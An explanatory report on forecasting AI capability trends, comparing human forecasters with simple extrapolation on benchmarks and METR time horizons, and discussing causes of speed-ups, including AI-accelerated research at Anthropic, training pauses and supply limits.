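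A forecaster can also expect a slowdown without expecting a plateau. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January 2026 update, calculates that horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. Ten-fold annual growth is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace that The Information reported in November 2026. The slowdown had not arrived by then, but the predicted period runs through the end of 2027.

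## How experts and forecasting platforms have used the trend

Human forecasters can adjust a trend instead of extending it at a fixed slope, because they may know that a new model is due or that developers have started to train for a benchmark. Their record since 2021 shows whether these adjustments help.

### The jump on MATH

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The two best known were MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

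*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared a forecasting contest's first predictions with the results. When the contest opened, the best MATH score was 6.9%. Forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and did not expect scores to pass 50% until 2025, but the June 2022 result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

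The forecasters missed the MATH result by 38 points, and a no-change forecast would have missed it by 43. Researchers had tested very few models on MATH by then, so the forecasters had no usable long-run rate.

The size of the forecasters' error depends heavily on the date, because Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question resolved. A day earlier, a no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right, and the forecasters would have been nearly 6 points too high. Their clearest mistake was to give a large jump almost no probability. Hypermind's software limited how wide some distributions could be, but this doesn't fully explain the mistake, because Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt paid separately, had no such limit and still put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

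One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who has no usable trend for a benchmark can still estimate how often such jumps happen on other benchmarks.

A year later, the forecasters knew about the jump and had to decide whether to expect another. A second 43-point gain would have raised the score from 50.3% to 94% by June 2023. The actual score was 69.6%, so extending the recent trend would have given a forecast 24 points too high, while assuming no change would have given one 19 points too low.

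Steinhardt did better than both rules. The result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast he registered in July 2022. He had looked at overall trends and also estimated how much each possible source of improvement, such as larger models or more training on maths, could add. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that most of these improvements happened, although he had forgotten that future models would also train on more data. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did about as well as Steinhardt.

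Hypermind's forecasters were again too cautious about MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

### People against simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a much broader tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with a strong record on general forecasting questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. Four AI outcomes surprised both groups. The table gives the average probability they had assigned to each of these outcomes.

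| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Some superforecasters started from an outdated level of performance. According to Steinhardt, they gave only a 5% chance in the tournament's first stage that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. He attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva's result, which came out around the time they were forecasting. They raised their forecasts in the later stage. The AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%.

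The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their errors on AI therefore don't reflect a general reluctance to predict change.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a no-change rule or a rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. FRI says the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. AI benchmark scores moved fast, so these results may not hold for AI alone.

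Earlier forecasts of AI progress did not show this pessimism. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 Metaculus questions on AI that had resolved by July 2021. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

#### The AI 2025 survey

By the end of 2024, forecasters had several benchmarks on which AI scores were rising quickly. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. The respondents were not typical of experts in general, since half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

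The survey covered the three benchmarks for which Pimpale and colleagues published trend forecasts, as well as FrontierMath and OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. The next table compares the survey medians in Epoch AI's analysis with those trend forecasts and with a forecast of no change. The no-change column includes the scores OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024.

| Benchmark | No change | Trend forecast | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 |
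|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the survey median missed by an average of 10 points and the no-change forecast by 30. Survey respondents did slightly worse than the trend forecasts on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench but much better on RE-Bench, where the trend forecast was for agents with less tuning. Three benchmarks are too few to show that human judgement adds anything to a long-run trend.

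Some forecasters' explanations of their Cybench answers suggest that they used the trend too little. Many stressed how hard the benchmark was instead of extending past scores. Others expected AI developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

FrontierMath is a rare case where forecasts can be compared before and after a sudden gain. When o3 was announced, within a month of the benchmark's release, the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Forecasters overreacted slightly, but their error fell by about two-thirds. Extrapolating the jump would have been far less accurate, since adding 22 points a month would have taken the score to 100% within four months.

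The starting score was also uncertain. OpenAI measured o3 at about 25%, but Epoch AI later measured it at 18.7% at most, and Epoch AI's tests determined the final result. The change of evaluator may therefore explain part of the apparent overreaction.

Forecasters' uncertainty was about right on these benchmarks. Respondents could give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average, 81% of these ranges contained it, with benchmarks varying from 70% to 87%. However, only about four in ten respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

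The same people did much worse on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that this doesn't explain the whole error. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

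A forecast of no change in public concern would have been more accurate than the median forecast. About 0.4% of Americans had named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was that this share would rise to 2%, but it rose to about 0.6%.

### One trend, two speeds

In 2026, forecasters disagreed about how fast METR's time horizons would grow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public, to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

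The next table shows the doubling time implied by each group's median. For comparison, it includes the 212-day and 104-day doubling times that Kwa and colleagues estimated for the 50% horizon.

| Forecast | 80% horizon at end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 hours | – |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 255 days |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days |
| Long-run rate | 3.5 hours | 212 days |
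| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 209 days |
| 2024 rate | 8.2 hours | 104 days |

Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were very close to the long-run rate, whether or not they calculated it. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' median forecast would now be right only if the record rose by less than 10% in almost eight months.

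The question has not resolved, but later results suggest the median was too low. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is reportedly about a work week. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the 80% horizons were between a sixth and a tenth of their 50% horizons. The same ratios would give Astra an 80% horizon of roughly 4 to 7 hours. This estimate is rough because METR has changed its tasks.

Experts expected a marked slowdown after 2026. Their median date for an 80% horizon of 8 hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. At the long-run rate, the horizon would reach 8 hours in September 2027. The experts' medians rise from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030, which implies one doubling every two and a half to three years. These medians come from separate questions, so individual experts may not have expected exactly this path.

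The panel was also cautious about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that the question will resolve at 33% or higher, although the problem set changes over time.

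This miss is less dramatic than it looks. According to a reader's comment on FRI's post, the set had only 15 problems, and the best earlier models had each solved one. A no-change forecast was therefore one problem (about 7%), while the experts expected about two and GPT-5.2 solved five. A score based on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Forecasters also had no long series of scores to extrapolate.

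#### Forecasters who followed the recent slope

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were much more willing to rely on the recent pace. In March 2026, traders in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* put the chance of a doubling time above seven months at only 5%. Their median was about 3.9 months, while the forecasts of FRI's experts a month later implied about seven. The two are not strictly comparable, because the traders were forecasting a fitted growth rate and the experts a level. But the doubling time of around 3.6 months reported in November is much closer to the traders' median than to the experts' implied figure.

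Manifold traders were also optimistic about Epoch AI's index, expecting it to rise even faster than its recent slope. The odds in *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 172. The index started the year at 154 and would end it at 165 at the long-run rate, or 169.5 at the slope since April 2024. Astra's score of 167 in September was already above the long-run forecast, but 5 points below the traders' median with four months to go.

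Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who came third in the AI 2025 survey, considered both rates when forecasting the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026. The longest horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, and she calculated that the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, which implies a doubling about every five months.

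Claude Opus 4.6 then reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of just over three months. She knew the 12-hour estimate was very noisy, but she had other evidence. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once, and AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler.

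At those two rates, the horizon would reach about 14 or 44 hours by early September. Astra's reported horizon of about a work week is much closer to 44. A large revision after one release seems to have improved the forecast, though this is a single example.

Cotra's forecasts of specific achievements are harder to score. In January, she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. In August, she judged in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

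A simple count doesn't clearly support this. AI had definitely completed two of the easier tasks, a Pokémon game and the hardest problem at the 2026 maths olympiad, and had probably completed a third. Her probabilities implied four by the end of the year, or about 2.5 by mid-August at an even pace. AI had completed at most one of the harder tasks, a publishable maths paper, and was still far from organising a wedding. Her estimate therefore depends on how early or easily she thinks AI completed particular tasks, which a count doesn't measure.

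#### Why low scores are hard to extrapolate

The largest forecasting errors tended to occur where initial scores were very low. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolation is often reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but misleading for tasks it can barely do. Erdil points to a list of AI capabilities from 2016 that included neither programming nor mathematics.

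The forecasting record partly supports him. MATH started at 6.9% and FrontierMath at 2%, and forecasters underestimated the sudden gains that followed on both. Their FrontierMath forecasts became quite accurate once the score reached 24%. But on Cybench, which started at 35%, they still missed by 20 points. A moderate starting score makes the trend easier to see, but doesn't ensure that forecasters use it.

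### Dates for general AI

In one large survey of AI researchers, described by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. These dates show how forecasts changed, but not which forecasters weighed recent progress correctly, because no forecast of when general AI will arrive has resolved.

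Repeated revisions in one direction can be a sign of underreaction. If forecasters can predict that they will give an earlier date next year, they should already give an earlier date now. But a few revisions in the same direction can also happen by chance, or because different surveys respond to the same news.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. In February 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario places 24 months after publication would come about 37 months after. The group graded its own predictions, but it found that its scenario had expected too much acceleration.

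*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that the project's staff did well in the AI 2025 forecasting survey. Of the three who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did particularly well on Cybench, where most people predicted too little progress. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case predicting too much progress.

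In April 2026, AI Futures moved its forecast dates earlier, citing shorter doubling times for METR's time horizons. This is consistent with its February grading, because progress can be slower than in a 2025 scenario and still faster than a forecaster expected at the start of 2026. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), relies less on time horizons. It combines them with revenue and uplift, which is how much AI speeds up coding. Uplift gets the most weight, partly because the group finds it clearer what level of uplift would correspond to fully automated coding.

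On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" instead moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, reaching August 2028. A median date can move later even if forecasters don't expect slower progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has the same chance of happening every month and gives a median date three years away. If a year passes without the event, the median is still three years away, so the date has moved a year later. The AI Futures and Metaculus forecasts also cover different events, so their opposite revisions are not a direct disagreement about the trend.

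General AI also involves many tasks that current systems can't do, and Erdil thinks trends are least useful for such tasks. He starts instead from the computing power of the human brain and how much computation it might take to discover an equally good learning algorithm. He estimates that the search has already used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations, and that evolution sets an upper limit of about 10^45. If every order of magnitude in between is equally likely to be enough, a thousandfold increase by 2030 gives about a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly above 10% because developers have options that evolution lacked. The calculation still extrapolates a trend, though in computing power rather than benchmark scores, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that each order of magnitude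 is equally likely.

So far, short-term accuracy has not helped to choose between long-term views. In FRI's tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risks. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

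## What causes a change of pace, and whether the cause helps to predict it

A forecaster who knows why progress sped up may be able to judge whether the faster pace will last without waiting for more scores. They have reason to extend the recent slope if the cause will continue, and to return to the long-run rate if it has ended. But several causes often occur at once, and even a correctly identified cause may have a much larger or smaller effect than expected.

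### Steady inputs and one-off gains

Much of the growth in AI capability comes from inputs that grow by a roughly constant factor each year. One is training compute, which Globaia, a science-communication organisation, estimates has grown four- or fivefold a year for frontier models. Another is better algorithms, which get more capability from the same compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms are worth another threefold, the combined effect is equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute each year. If every twelvefold increase adds the same number of points to a capability index, the index rises in a straight line.

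METR researcher Joel Becker treats such trend lines as good default forecasts because they have persisted across very large changes in scale, according to AI Engineer's summary of his talk. But he thinks slower growth in inputs would flatten them, and an advance comparable to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could steepen them.

Reinforcement learning can cause a jump in capability when a developer first uses it at scale, and a period of faster growth while the developer raises its share of compute. That share can't rise indefinitely. Suppose total compute grows 4-fold a year and reinforcement learning starts with 0.5% of it. If the developer raises that share tenfold each year, compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold a year and reaches half the total after two years. After that, it can grow little faster than the total. If capability depends on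 the logarithm of this compute, the yearly gain then falls by about 60%, and a forecaster could not have predicted the fall from earlier scores.

Computation at the time of answering works in a similar way. A developer gets a one-off gain in scores when it adopts the technique of having a model reason at length before answering. Longer reasoning can raise scores further, but ten times as much also makes each answer about ten times as expensive. Forecasters can depend least on gains from work aimed at particular benchmarks. Such work can raise scores quickly until the benchmark saturates, and may do little for other tasks.

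### The change of 2024

Epoch AI's trend line rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for other models. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. That gap equals about nine months of progress at 6 points a year. It then grows by roughly 8 points a year, so after about seven months the steeper slope accounts for more of the gap than the initial 4.7 points.

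Epoch AI's table contains several pairs of similar models from the same developer, one with reasoning and one without. Comparing the models in each pair gives a rough idea of the one-off gain from reasoning.

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | o1-preview (September 2024), 135.8 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), 139.7 | 6.6 |
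| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024), 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025), 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025), 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025), 144.8 | 5.7 |

Three of the four gains are about 6 or 7 points. The Gemini pair is the exception, but its first score is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 124 to 137. Each developer gets most of this gain only once, so it can't explain why reasoning models kept improving faster afterwards.

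Epoch AI names three changes that happened within a few months of each other: models began to write out their reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models used more computation to answer. The index can't separate their effects. Separating them would be useful for forecasting because a developer adopts written reasoning only once but can increase the other two for years.

#### Did the change come too early?

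One objection to the reasoning explanation is that the faster trend began before reasoning models existed. In an earlier edition of its index, Epoch AI found that the trend sped up on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released.

The early date may be partly an artefact of the method. A bent line can change slope but can't jump, so if the data contain a jump, the line has to steepen beforehand to reach the higher level. If the reasoning line in Epoch AI's two-line fit is extended backwards, it meets the other line in early February 2024. A jump and a faster rate in September could therefore produce a fitted bend several months earlier.

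The non-reasoning models better support the objection. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points over the next year, up to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's rate of 6 points a year averages a year of almost no progress with one nearly as fast as the reasoning trend. The first 3.5 points of the later gain came within 16 weeks, from models released by June 2024, before anyone could use o1.

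This has at least two possible explanations. Developers may have started using more reinforcement learning before they released models that reason at length, in which case the proposed cause is roughly right but mislabelled. Or GPT-4 may have been so far ahead of other models that they needed a year to catch up. In the earlier edition of the index, the frontier rose by about 13 points a year between GLaM in December 2021 and GPT-4. GLaM's score is very uncertain, but if that rate is about right, the unusual period was the slow year after GPT-4, and the pace since that year has been close to normal.

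Both explanations support a forecast well above 6 points a year. If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, though, the pace should fall when developers can no longer increase the share of compute they devote to it. If 2023 was just a slow year, the faster pace has no special cause that could run out.

#### Gains in mathematics and programming

The speed-up may also be narrower than it appears on a general index. Epoch AI found it on three measures that mostly cover mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately trained models for these subjects, where a computer can check an answer and reward the model if it is right. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

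Knowing the cause helps most when forecasting progress on other kinds of tasks. Scores from coding benchmarks can't show how fast models are improving at a skill like legal negotiation. But if the faster pace comes from automatic checking, a forecaster has a reason to use the recent slope for programming and a slower rate for negotiation. Progress on WeirdML hasn't sped up, which suggests that the faster pace doesn't apply even to all programming.

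### What a forecaster could have known in late 2024

At the end of 2024, a forecaster knew that reasoning had produced a large gain and that OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3. Within two months, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had also released reasoning models. These releases showed that other developers could copy the technique, but they were weak evidence about the future pace, because DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored slightly below o1.

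A better test was whether later reasoning models would improve on o1 faster than the old rate. The table starts from o1's score of 142.67 in December 2024 and compares later records with two forecasts. One assumes a one-off jump followed by growth of 6 points a year, and the other assumes a lasting rate of 14 points a year. No one knew the rate of 14 at the time, so the table only shows how long it took for the scores to distinguish the two explanations.

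| Record | Months after o1 | Jump, then old rate | Lasting faster rate | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4 | 144.6 | 147.3 | 147.1 |
| o3-pro | 6 | 145.5 | 149.4 | 147.5 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 146.5 | 151.6 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 12 | 148.6 | 156.4 | 155.1 |

After four months the faster rate looked right, but after six the actual score was almost exactly halfway between the two forecasts. It took about a year for the faster rate to become clearly the better fit. A forecaster who switched to the faster rate in December 2024 because of what caused the change would have done so up to a year earlier than one who waited for the scores.

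They could also have badly misjudged its size. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments he had found reasonably compelling for very fast progress that year. Developers were greatly increasing reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. He had thought this might bring METR's 50% time horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. Developers did both, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of 8 hours.

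Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with about 210 historically. Progress was thus roughly 50% faster than before, with no very large jumps. The cause was real and it pointed in the right direction, but it didn't tell him how much faster progress would be. (He was describing a plausible outcome, not his central forecast.)

A known cause is better used to adjust the probability that the faster rate will last. If the possible rates are 6 and 14 points a year, raising that probability from 50% to 80% moves the average forecast from 10 points to 12.4. That is a useful improvement if the faster rate lasts, and it adds only 2.4 points of error over a year if it doesn't.

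### AI systems that speed up AI research

The causes described so far can fade, which would make a recent slope too steep for forecasting. AI that helps build better AI could instead make even the latest slope too shallow, because models may speed up research more as they improve.

#### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic looks for acceleration by calculating a slope ratio. It fits two connected straight lines to its models' scores on its own version of the ECI, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means no change of pace and a ratio of 2 means a doubling. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, gives the results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026:

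| Model at which the slope changes | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 comes from only about two months of progress, and a one-off jump has a very large effect over so short a period. If the old rate is r points a year and a model gains J extra points once, the ratio measured over t years is about

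ratio = 1 + J / (r × t)

With r = 15 and a one-time jump of 5 points, the ratio is 3.0 after two months, 1.7 after six and 1.3 after a year. If the rate had doubled for good, the ratio would stay at 2. Checking whether the ratio falls as more models come out can therefore help a forecaster distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in the rate.

Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic attributed the faster pace to advances by human researchers. In any case, the slope reflects the work that went into a model, and can't show how much that model will speed up development of the next one.

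The choice of date matters on public data too. This comparison uses the record-setting models in Epoch AI's table from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, and divides the gain in each period by the time it took. The later pace is 1.2 times the earlier one if the later period starts with GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and 0.9 times if it starts with GPT-5.2 Pro two months later. The public frontier up to June 2026 therefore gives little sign that the pace doubled.

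#### METR's assessment

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to non-public data. They held about 15 interviews and examined the scores of unreleased models, training compute and internal surveys. According to the summary quoted by Mowshowitz, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

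The best-documented evidence for this is that the slope of Anthropic's index rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, a ratio of 1.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have been behind the frontier in 2025, in which case some of its later progress was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other developers may have tuned their earlier models more heavily to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. The ratio also depends as much on the earlier slope as on the later one. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would give a ratio of 1.45.

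Anthropic's published figures were lower than METR's 1.9. In August, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The private version of the same report had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In September, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure in a later card, for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

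METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains both of Anthropic's later estimates, so these figures conflict less than the headlines suggest. Whether Anthropic has passed a factor of 2 matters for its safety commitments, but a forecaster would make much the same prediction with 1.9 as with 2. The larger uncertainty is whether the faster pace will last, and one year of data is too little to tell.

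#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. This counts against the idea that Anthropic just did one unusually large training run, although outsiders can't check the figures.

The timing suggests that causes other than AI's contribution to AI research were important at the start. METR measures the speed-up from October 2025, but Claude led only 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August, by the company's own ratings as Globaia reports them. AI can speed up work without leading it, and Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the benefit came from this kind of help. But METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

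Direct measures of AI's contribution are hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the code is of similar quality, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, but others at METR disagree.

A simple economic model shows why the multiplier shrinks. Suppose research output is proportional to C^a × W^(1−a), where C is code, W is all other work and a is the importance of code. If a is 1/3 and W stays the same, 8 times as much code only doubles the output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. Doubling researchers' output may not double the pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power. In informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest AI model let them work up to 12 times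 faster.

People also disagree about whether progress on tests carries over to real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. The length of tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those trends predicted. If he is right, AI's benefit to research could grow more slowly than benchmark scores.

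#### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. His reason for the redactions, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), is that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. The public therefore can't see the information that would best help a forecaster decide whether the pace will last.

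Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic, because it depends on the company's cooperation. METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Even if METR's judgement is independent, the data are still uncertain. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to verify.

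#### A one-off speed-up or a feedback loop

Some forecasters changed their views a great deal after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's factor of 2 and its share of 80% that AI alone is speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which matches 2^0.8. That is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. All six forecasters now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

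Their conclusion depends on whether the speed-up will keep growing, which the assessment doesn't establish. Suppose the index is rising by 29 points a year. The pace could fall back to 15, stay at 29, or keep increasing. For the last case, assume that every further 29 points doubles the pace. These are the gains from today:

| Months from now | Back to 15 a year | Stays at 29 a year | Feedback loop |
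|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 17.8 |
| 12 | 15 | 29 | 49 |

A steady pace and a feedback loop differ by less than a point after three months, well within the error of a typical score, and by 20 points after a year. A forecaster who waits until the scores clearly differ can't give much warning. Extending the recent slope gives the middle column, which would be much too high if the speed-up was temporary and too low by even more if it comes from a feedback loop.

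The newest public score looks like an unusually large gain, but it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier trend because Epoch AI has since re-estimated its index's scale. Globaia's November 2026 chart of the index puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Epoch AI's trend line from September gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. The change in scale is visible in GPT-4's score, which is 122 in the newer data instead of 126.

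### Pauses and supply limits

A slowdown can begin months before it affects any score, because developers train models for months before releasing them. Suppose each model takes six months from the start of training to release, and no leading developer starts a new training run from September to November. Releases would continue as usual until the end of February, stop from March to May, and resume in June.

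In January, the scores do not yet show the pause, so a forecast that extends the line to the following September will be 3.5 points too high. In June, a forecast based on the recent slope will be too low. The frontier has risen by only 3.5 points in six months, or 7 points a year, which is half the pace that is about to return. A forecaster who knew about the pause would lower the January forecast and ignore the slow spring when forecasting in June.

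The training pauses of 2026 were less complete than this. If only one developer pauses, a rival may set the next record and the frontier may hardly change. A developer may also finish a model and withhold it for safety reasons. That slows the public frontier more than it slows research, so a later release can look like a sudden jump.

Limits on the supply of chips or electricity would have a longer-lasting effect. If training compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, it would add half as much per year to a capability index that rises with the logarithm of compute. Past scores could not be used to predict this slowdown, because they reflect chips developers already had. Orders for chips and plans for new data centres would be better predictors.

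METR saw no evidence of a serious limit on Anthropic's algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But it is not confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

Companies and governments could also choose to slow down. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Lifland and colleagues exclude a substantial deliberate slowdown from their main forecasts, so anyone using those forecasts has to estimate its probability separately. For example, if there is a 25% chance that a slowdown halves growth over the coming year, the expected gain falls from 14 points without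 a slowdown to about 12.
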